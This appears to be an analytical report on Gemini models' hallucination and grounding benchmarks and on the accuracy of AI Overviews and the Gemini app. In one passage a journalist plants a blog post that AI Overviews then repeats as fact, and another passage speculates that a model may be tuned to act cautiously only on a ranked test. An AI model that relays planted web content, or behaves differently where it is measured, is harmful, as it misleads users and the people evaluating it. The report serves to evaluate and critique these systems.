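This handicap seems to affect mainly the older Gemini models. On Search, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13th and Gemini 2.5 Flash last. The filters therefore can't be relied on to offset a grader's bias toward the newest Gemini model. They also don't apply to Parametric, where the team used open-weight models to find the hard questions.

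### What private prompts protect against

About half of the prompts in each FACTS test are private. If a developer trains a model on the public half, the model's score should rise there but not on the private half. Kaggle also runs all the evaluations, so developers can't pick their best run or choose their own settings.

A model can score higher on the public prompts than on the private ones without having trained on them. In the first results for FACTS Grounding, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.5% on the public half and 70.9% on the private half, but Anthropic had released the model before Google published any of the prompts. Jacovi and colleagues divided the prompts at random, but the two halves evidently weren't equally hard for every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better on the private half, 84.3% to 82.9%. For the 2025 suite, Cheng and colleagues published only the combined scores,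 so readers can't check for such a gap.

The private half offers little protection against Google, because Google wrote the prompts and its subsidiary Kaggle stores them. A model trained on both halves would show no suspicious gap between its scores on them. That doesn't mean Google has done this, but other companies and the public have to take its word that the Gemini developers keep away from the private prompts. Rivals may also see some of these prompts, though not the reference answers, because Kaggle has to send the prompts to a company's servers to test its model.

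*Position* (2025), a paper on the outside testing of AI systems, argues that an evaluator's independence or results are hard to trust when the evaluator has too little privacy. Google tried one remedy in August 2026, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The test runs in a sealed environment on Google Cloud, where the evaluator can't see the model's parameters and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts.

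The software came from the non-profit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organizations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. AVERI, which works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google couldn't see the model's responses either.

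This arrangement protects outside evaluators' questions from Google. It would not protect the existing FACTS prompts, which Google already has, so outsiders would have to write and keep a new set of questions. Secrecy also would not fix wrong reference answers or a biased judge.

Outsiders can run the public FACTS prompts with their own judges. *MedRiskEval* did so, but with a milder scoring rule, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Google's. Doroshenko's figures from March 2026 come from Kaggle's leaderboard, so they are not a separate check. SimpleQA Verified is easier to repeat because it is fully public, and Epoch AI has repeated it. A full audit of FACTS would need access to the private prompts, which only Google can grant.

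### Right once or right every time

Like most benchmarks, these tests usually score a model on a single response to each question, so even with an unbiased judge, they wouldn't show whether the model would give the same answer again. FACTS Parametric has its judge grade each response three times, but this only reduces grading errors.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 76% on that test could mean that it always answers the same 76% of questions correctly, or that it has a 76% chance of getting any given question right. If someone asked every question four times, the model would be right all four times on 76% of the questions in the first case, but on only 33% in the second.

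Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of consistency on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 easy prompts in 136 families, each made up of one original prompt and three variations. For one prompt, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. For another, it must give the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with images and 228 with text alone.

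The main measure gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent. Its chance of passing a family is

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72

A model that looks almost perfect on a single try would then fail more than a quarter of the families. The same model would pass almost every family if it needed only one correct answer in four attempts at each prompt.

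Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed an average of only 85.8% of families. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, these are some of the results on the strict measure:

| Model | Families passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 80.5% |
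| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 73.7% |
| Lowest-scoring model | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%. Its errors must therefore cluster in a small number of families. An average can't show users which tasks are unreliable. In this test they were mostly visual, since errors of perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

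Humanity's First Exam measures consistency on easy tasks, not factuality or grounding. Tasks such as counting mugs require no knowledge of obscure facts and give the model no long document to follow. A model could pass every family of tasks and still invent a date of birth, perhaps the same one each time. Applying the method to factuality would mean asking the questions in a test like FACTS Parametric several times and in several wordings.

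The prompts are also harder than the name suggests. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' scores. An original prompt qualified only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure on it would look absurd. The failure rates therefore reflect known weak spots, and models would probably make fewer errors on everyday questions.

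Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, lists two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, ahead of the third-placed Gemini 4 Neon on Google's test. Publishing a test that a rival leads is a sign of Google's openness, but the choice of prompts may have helped OpenAI a little. Of the five models used to find difficult prompts, two were Gemini models, two were Claude models and one was an OpenAI model. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the test contains more prompts that are hard for Gemini and Claude than prompts that are hard for GPT.

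## Did Gemini's hallucination rates fall?

Gemini models gave fewer wrong answers to closed-book questions in 2026 than in early 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it answered more questions correctly. The next models, up to Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, reduced wrong answers mostly by declining more of the questions they would have got wrong. Grounding improved up to Gemini 2.5 Pro but got worse with Gemini 3 Pro.

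Whether the hallucination rate fell with Gemini 3 Pro depends on the definition. Wrong answers fell as a share of all questions, but stayed at 88% of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. That share didn't fall until Gemini 3.1 Pro, three months later.

### Scores from the same test and version

Several tests changed their judges or questions during this period, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Each row of this table therefore uses one version of one test. AA-Omniscience is the closed-book test run by Artificial Analysis, and its hallucination rate is a percentage of only the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

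| Test and version | Measure | Gemini models, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, version 1 | Score | 1.5 Pro 80.0%, 2.0 Flash 83.6%, 2.5 Pro 87.8% |
| FACTS Grounding, version 2 | Score | 2.5 Pro 74.2%, 3 Pro 69.0% |
| FACTS Multimodal | Accuracy | 2.5 Pro 46.9%, 3 Pro 46.1% |
| FACTS Parametric | Accuracy | 2.5 Pro 63.2%, 3 Pro 76.4% |
| FACTS Search | Accuracy | 2.5 Pro 63.9%, 3 Pro 83.8% |
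| FACTS Score | Average of the four tests | 2.5 Pro 62.1, 3 Pro 68.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy | 2.5 Pro 54.5%, 3 Pro 72.1% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Accuracy | 3 Pro 56%, 3.1 Pro 55%, 4 Argon 50% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Hallucination rate | 2.5 Pro 88%, 3 Pro 88%, 3.1 Pro 50%, 4 Argon 15% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Hallucination rate, cheaper Flash models | 2.5 Flash 88%, 3 Flash 91%, 3.5 Flash 61% |
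| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Accuracy | 4 Argon 48%, 4 Carbon 58% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Hallucination rate | 4 Argon 4%, 4 Carbon 11% |

The first row mixes two sizes of model, since Gemini 2.0 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in that row is also close to about 89%, the highest score a model could get given the old judges' errors.

### More correct answers in Gemini 3 Pro

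Gemini 3 Pro's FACTS Score was 6.7 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the results Cheng and colleagues published, scores rose by 19.9 points on the search test and 13.2 on the memory test, but fell by 5.2 on the grounding test and 0.8 on the image test. The average of the grounding and image scores fell by 3 points.

Gemini 3 Pro's drop on images could easily be due to chance. It covered the essential facts slightly more often than its predecessor (68.4% against 67.7%) and avoided contradictions slightly less often (57.3% against 58.8%).

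The 5.2-point drop in grounding is less likely to be due to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points between two equally good models. If the judges' measured error rates applied exactly, the drop would mean that about 14 more responses in every hundred contained an ungrounded claim. But those error rates don't fit every model, and longer responses could also have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score.

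The improvement in memory appeared on two tests with different questions. Google DeepMind reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In an earlier run of that test by Haas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 43.6% of the questions wrongly and declined only 1.1%. Gemini 3 Pro can't have answered more than 27.9% wrongly, even if it attempted every question, so wrong answers fell by at least 15 percentage points. The rise in correct answers is large enough to explain that drop even if Gemini 3 Pro declined no more questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FACTS Parametric, the other test, Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1.4% of the questions.

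The gain on FACTS Search is harder to interpret. Wrong answers fell by about half, but better memory may account for some of the drop. The filter that removed questions Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory may also have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, since the two models probably knew many of the same facts.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Google wrote the FACTS questions, so an outside test is a useful check. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues used a language model to write the questions from academic and industry sources. The grader marks each response correct, wrong, partly correct or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses not marked correct. The test also reports accuracy and an index, which is the number of correct answers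 minus wrong ones per 100 questions. The index runs from −100 to 100, and declining a question leaves it unchanged.

Accuracy and the hallucination rate are enough to work out the other quantities. If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is H × (1 − A), and

index = 100 × (A − H × (1 − A))

For Gemini 4 Argon on version 1, A is 0.50 and H is 0.15. The model therefore answered 7.5% of all questions wrongly, and the formula gives an index of 42.5. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an index of 42.

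The index and the hallucination rate reward different behavior. The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Answering never improves the hallucination rate, even when the answer is correct, so a low rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model that can run on a phone and is far too small to answer most of the questions correctly.

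### The same rate with fewer wrong answers

When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro third for accuracy, behind xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released soon afterward, was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked below Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro must have beaten it by at least as much. Yet both Gemini models had a hallucination rate of 88%.

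These results are compatible because the 88% applies only to questions the model didn't answer correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro had at least 14 fewer of those per hundred than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It therefore gave at least 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, a clear improvement. When it lacked the answer, however, it was still just as likely to guess instead of admitting that it didn't know.

Gemini 3 Flash followed the same pattern a month later. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), it had the highest accuracy of any model tested at the time and a hallucination rate of 91%, three points higher than both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

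### More declined questions from Gemini 3.1 Pro onward

The rate first dropped sharply with Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports a fall from 88% to 50%, with accuracy about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. Seven months later, Gemini 4 Argon reached 15% on the same version of the test, but its accuracy was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The published accuracies and rates translate into these approximate results per 1,000 questions:

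| Test version and model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Gemini 3 Pro | 560 | 387 | 53 | 41% |
| Version 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 550 | 225 | 225 | 29% |
| Version 1, Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 | 13% |
| Version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |

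Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, wrong answers fell by about 310 per 1,000 questions and correct answers by 60, because the newer model declined to answer more often. Greater knowledge can't directly explain the drop in wrong answers, since the newer model also gave fewer correct ones, and neither can better use of sources, since the model had none to use.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's extra caution mainly reduced wrong answers. It declined, or answered only partly, about 172 more questions than Gemini 3 Pro, and gave 10 fewer correct answers and 162 fewer wrong ones. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined 172 of its attempted questions at random, it would have lost about 102 correct answers and avoided only 70 wrong ones. One explanation is that Gemini 3.1 Pro has better discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues consider the lack of this ability the main obstacle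 to useful abstention. But the models may also differ in knowledge. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned some new facts while declining questions it could have answered, the two changes would partly cancel out, and the net drop of 10 would understate how many correct answers were lost to caution.

Hallucination rates also fell in the cheaper models. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 61% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, 31 percentage points below Gemini 3 Flash. The newer model's index score rose by 11 points, slightly less than the lower hallucination rate alone would have produced, so its accuracy probably stayed level or fell slightly.

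Gemini 3.1 Pro may be less cautious on other tests, however. When Epoch AI ran SimpleQA Verified without telling models to guess, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer only 2% of the questions. If its accuracy was close to Gemini 3 Pro's 72%, it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than 90% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 50% on AA-Omniscience. The two tests differ in their subjects and instructions, and either difference could affect how often a model declines.

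### Gemini 4 and the 4.2% figure

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) is wrong about almost every part of its claim that the "unreleased" Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time on AA-Omniscience v1.1.

The 4.2% figure appears to belong to Gemini 4 Argon rather than Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's results page, lists a rate of 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon doesn't fit this description, but Argon does, with an accuracy of 48%.

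Argon's 4.2% is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not of all questions. That works out at about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions asked. Carbon's 11% is equivalent to between 4 and 5 per 100.

Google had also released Carbon by then. It announced the model on October 28 and at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity organizations. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that it became generally available on November 10, which was three days before the date on Voss's article.

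The benchmark claim in Martindale's headline, that Carbon is the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, is closer to the truth. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon had the second-lowest hallucination rate of any model, after Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%.

Despite its higher rate, Carbon is a better choice than Argon unless a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Per 1,000 questions, Carbon gave about 100 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones, which raised its index from 46 to 54. It was less knowledgeable on the test than Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly, 10 points more than Carbon.

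Argon's results differ considerably between the two versions of the test. Version 1.1, released on October 27, dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models scored an average of 2 points lower on the new index, but Argon scored 4 points higher. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%.

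One possible reason is that faulty questions distort the results of a cautious model most. If 40 of 1,000 questions had wrong reference answers and a model answered all 40 correctly, the grader would add 40 errors to its total. That is a moderate increase for a model with 150 real errors, but it triples the total for a model with 20. Google may also have updated Argon between the two tests, since only selected users had access to it at the time. Whatever the reason, a chart that joined the two versions would show Gemini's rate falling from 50% to 4% between February and October, even though about a quarter of that drop came after September and involved no new model.

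Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google says that Neon had the lowest hallucination rate yet in internal tests with Antigravity, its tool for coding agents. This result doesn't belong in the table's series because mistakes during coding work, such as referring to a function that doesn't exist, are a different problem from wrong answers to closed-book questions. It still matters to ordinary users because Neon has replaced Argon in the Gemini app, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026).

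### Summaries and the Vectara leaderboard

Closed-book tests can't show whether Gemini has become better at using sources. Vectara, which sells software for searching business documents, runs a leaderboard that measures grounding in summaries. Each model summarizes the same documents, and a classifier called HHEM compares every summary with its source. The leaderboard's hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the classifier finds inconsistent with the source.

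In October 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked second on this leaderboard with a rate of 0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. A specialized model from AntGroup ranked first with 0.6%. The test then used about 831 documents, so Gemini produced about six inconsistent summaries, one more than the AntGroup model.

Vectara later switched to a larger and harder set of documents. Voss gives a rate of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as of July 2026, compared with 5% for a Mistral model and 7% for GPT-5.4. The increase from 0.7% on the older test doesn't show that Gemini became less faithful, because the documents changed as well as the model. The 3.3% figure also needs confirmation, since the same article contains mistakes about Gemini 4 Carbon.

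Rates on Vectara's leaderboard are far lower than those on FACTS Grounding. An experimental release of Gemini 2.0 Flash failed 16.4% of the prompts in version 1 of Google's test, compared with 0.7% on Vectara's. Short summaries contain fewer claims than answers to detailed requests, and the two tests' graders probably make different mistakes, so a reported hallucination rate depends on the test as much as on the model.

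The evidence for better use of sources is mixed. Grounding scores rose up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and then fell, while search scores improved greatly with Gemini 3 Pro, perhaps partly because of better memory. The Kaggle results Doroshenko reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro continue this split, although the model's lower average across grounding and images could come from either test.

### Factuality research or general progress?

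In its announcement of the FACTS suite, Google DeepMind presents Gemini 3 Pro's results as representative of the company's long-term commitment to accessible and useful information, but doesn't attribute them to a particular method. The announcement compares two finished models, which can differ in size, training data, reasoning and later training all at once. To isolate the effect of factuality training, Google would have to compare two copies of a model that differ only in that training, as it did for the first Gemini in 2023.

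The pattern of the scores suggests that the jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro came from general progress. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rises with model size but the hallucination rate does not. Gemini 3 Pro had much higher accuracy and an unchanged hallucination rate, as would be expected of a larger model.

Size is probably not the whole explanation, though. Gemini 3 Flash cost a quarter as much per token as Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests a smaller model, but its accuracy was about the same. It also used more than twice as many tokens as Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete Artificial Analysis' set of tests. Longer reasoning may have helped it recall more facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues at Google demonstrated and explained this effect in *Thinking to Recall*, but the paper doesn't establish that Google trained Gemini 3 Flash with their method.

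Scale is a weaker explanation for the 38-point fall in hallucination rate from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models had the same price and similar accuracy, and 3.1 Pro used only about 2% more tokens. A change in training that affected when the model answers is more likely than a large increase in size. Google researchers had already studied such training. In experiments by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, using "I don't know" as the training response to questions the model didn't know the answers to cut wrong answers by more than half, though it also reduced correct ones somewhat. Factuality research therefore plausibly contributed, but other developers also know these methods, and Google could have achieved the same result simply by penalizing wrong answers more heavily.

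Public rankings gave Google another reason to make the change. Between December 2025 and February 2026, AA-Omniscience became one of the ten tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on AA-Omniscience in February. In the current index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%.

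That 5% can determine which model ranks first. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led the index at its October launch, with 59 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. If Carbon's hallucination rate had been 50%, like Opus 5.5's, instead of its actual 11%, it would have scored about 2 points less and lost the lead.

The timing doesn't prove that Google trained Gemini 3.1 Pro with the ranking in mind, and work on the model may have begun before the index changed. But a model trained mainly to do well on one test might be cautious there and guess elsewhere, which would fit Gemini 3.1 Pro's low hedging rate on SimpleQA Verified. A model that follows each test's instructions about guessing would produce the same pattern. Running both tests with identical instructions would help separate these explanations. Asking Gemini 4 Argon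 to guess on every question would show how many of the questions it declines it could answer correctly.

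## Accuracy in Google's products: AI Overviews and the Gemini app

Most people use Gemini through Google Search or the Gemini app, where they ask their own questions and the model can use the web. Benchmark gains only partly carry over to these products. When Google moved AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct answers rose, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell.

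### How search results become an answer

Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that a summary would add to the ordinary results and that they can produce a good one. Google doesn't publish the criteria. A custom Gemini model then summarizes pages from the web, with links to the pages that should support each part of the text. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, note that this design is meant to make every claim traceable to a source. The Gemini app, a chatbot, can also search the web, but it attaches links less consistently.

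Errors can enter at three points, the first of which is the choice of pages. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, describes an Overview that gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages the Overview linked to, a Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both years.

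The model can also misread an accurate page. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's website, which lists Ma as a member, but the Overview stated that there was no record of his induction.

A citation can be wrong even if the sentence is right. In 2025 the Gemini app explained the causes of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News" but gave five links, none of them to CBC, so a reader who wanted to check the explanation would have had to look for the source themselves.

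### The errors of May 2024

Soon after AI Overviews launched in the United States, users shared screenshots of absurd answers. One Overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another gave a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat. In *AI Overviews*, a post published that month, Google wrote that these errors were real but many other screenshots were fake.

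Google said that, unlike chatbots, AI Overviews generally don't make things up, because they show only information that top search results support. It blamed the errors on misunderstood questions, misread web pages and a lack of good information. Almost nobody had written seriously about eating rocks, so the Overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The suggestion to use glue came from a joke on a discussion forum.

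The answer about rocks was grounded but false, as benchmarks define those terms. It would pass a test like FACTS Grounding because the model followed its source. The error was in choosing that source and failing to recognize it as satire.

Google made more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. It limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead, and stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of question. Google reported that Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so this figure isn't an error rate. Google said only that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows extracts from web pages.

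A shortage of good pages also makes the feature easy to manipulate. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists. A day later, Google named him as the top competitor. A Google spokesperson replied that most such examples are searches people wouldn't really make. That is probably true of this search, but someone promoting a little-known product could use the same method on searches that customers do make.

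Google wrote in 2024 that it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news. ADM+S, an Australian research center, found them on nearly half of the political and news searches it examined, whereas Xu and colleagues found them on only 7.5% of trending political searches. The wording of the searches may explain much of the gap, since questions in Xu and colleagues' study produced an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches.

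### Correct answers with unsupportive links

At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi ran SimpleQA's 4,326 questions through Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each AI Overview contained the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported every claim in the Overview.

| | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
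|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct Overviews that their links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

The 54% is calculated from the two figures above it, while Oumi reported the 39% directly. Accuracy rose by 6 points, but a smaller share of Overviews were both correct and fully checkable. This resembles the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which recalled more facts than its predecessor but scored lower on grounding. The model may not be the only cause, since Google could have changed other parts of Search in those four months.

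"Correct" refers only to the answer to the question. An Overview that correctly gives the year a museum opened would still count as correct if it added two false details about the building. The check for support covers those details, which is one reason its results are so much worse.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Both criticisms have some merit. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, as OpenAI estimated, they could account for up to a third of the 9% of Overviews that Oumi marked as incorrect in February. But both rounds included the same faulty questions, so these errors don't explain the change in results. They also have little effect on the measure of support, which compares an Overview with its links rather than with a reference answer.

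Oumi's method has other weaknesses. HallOumi++ received only the passages that the links pointed to, along with page titles and addresses, so the model could reject a claim that appeared elsewhere on the same page. Oumi also excluded Overviews if it couldn't locate all of their cited passages. It checked its judge models by hand on small samples, in one case 25 Overviews. Oumi also sells tools for building such models.

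The newspaper article included Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would give 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an Overview. Xu and colleagues found that 13.7% of trending searches produced one, and at that rate the figure would be about 7 million. This estimate is still rough, because most searches are easier than SimpleQA questions.

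### Checking claims against the cited pages

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial questions by using searches that Google itself listed as trending in the United States. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 of these and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages:

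| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Sources disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one source had 2023) |
| Contradicted by a source | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source described a flight around it without entering orbit) |
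| Not in any source | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The last three groups make up 11.0% of claims. Only 41.9% of the Overviews had no such claim, so most would fail under the strict rule in FACTS Grounding. The errors are concentrated in some Overviews rather than spread evenly. An average Overview has about 13 claims, so if each claim independently had an 89% chance of support, only about 22% of Overviews would be free of errors.

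The 11% figure measures whether the linked pages support a claim, and a claim can be true without that support. Tickets may well have been on sale at AXS, for example, but a reader couldn't have learned this from the linked pages. The contradicted claims are more serious because a page that Google offers as evidence conflicts with the Overview.

The pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same screen. But the credibility of the sources had almost no relationship to how faithfully an Overview followed them (a correlation of about 0.05). Choosing credible pages and summarizing them accurately therefore seem to be separate problems, and better sources alone would probably not solve the second.

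Some of the apparent errors came from the audit itself. The researchers couldn't collect text from sites such as YouTube and Facebook, so a claim that came from a video looked unsupported. If every claim that might have come from such a site was supported, the rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims in the climate category appeared to have support, largely because weather forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages.

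Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. That is reassuring, but 20 examples of each kind are too few to rule out an error rate of about 10% for that kind. Both incorrect verdicts were too generous. The sample of searches was also skewed toward sports, which made up just over half. Health had the highest share of supported claims, 94.8%, but this figure came from only 74 Overviews.

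Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, while Oumi found support for only 67% at almost the same time. The results probably differ mainly because Oumi's questions were harder and its judge received short passages, while Xu and colleagues' judge received the full text of each page. As with SAFE, the amount of evidence a checker receives can change a product's score.

### News answers in the Gemini app

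The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. In the study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four chatbots (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Most of the broadcasters translated the questions into their own languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

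The broadcasters collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025, when the free Gemini app ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An issue was "significant" if it could materially affect the answer, for example by misleading a reader. These are the shares of answers with significant issues:

| Type of issue | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
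|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy | 14% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Quotations, among answers that had any | 20% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Missing context | 13% | 10% | 23% | 10% |

Gemini's 76% counts answers with significant issues of any kind, and nearly all of them had a sourcing issue. Only about 4% of Gemini's answers had other significant issues but none with sourcing. Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors of the four assistants, though its lead over Perplexity could be due to chance. However, it made more minor factual errors than the others. With those included, half of its answers had some inaccuracy, about the same share as ChatGPT's.

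Missing links and faulty attributions explain most of Gemini's sourcing problem. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it attributed information to a broadcaster or another source incorrectly or in a way that couldn't be checked, while no other chatbot did this in more than 4%. The EBU suspects that its own prompts contributed, because each one began by asking the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible. Gemini may have named the broadcaster without using its articles. Most users don't make such a request, so they would probably see fewer false attributions. The prompts are less likely to explain the missing links.

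Some answers had no links because Gemini had apparently not searched. When a Dutch broadcaster asked who the Pope was, Gemini named Francis, who had died the month before, and suggested looking for articles on the broadcaster's website. When asked why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space for nine months, it denied that this had happened and suggested the user was thinking of a science fiction film. A closed-book test would show that the model lacked these facts, but not whether the app would look them up.

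The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. By the later test, the share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems had fallen from 46% to 25% on the BBC's questions, the largest improvement of the four chatbots. Each round had fewer than 100 answers per chatbot, and easier questions may account for some of the improvement, because the later round was less likely to include fast-moving stories. The share with sourcing problems stayed at about 47%, well below the 72% for all broadcasters. This gap may exist partly because chatbots gave direct links more consistently in English than in other languages.

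The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. To limit bias, they hid the chatbots' names and had a second team check every significant issue that a journalist reported. That check could remove false alarms, but it wouldn't find errors the journalist had missed.

### Changing facts and changing products

FACTS Search uses only questions with stable answers, so it leaves out questions whose answers change, which the broadcasters' study included. In that study, 47% of the four chatbots' answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of their answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

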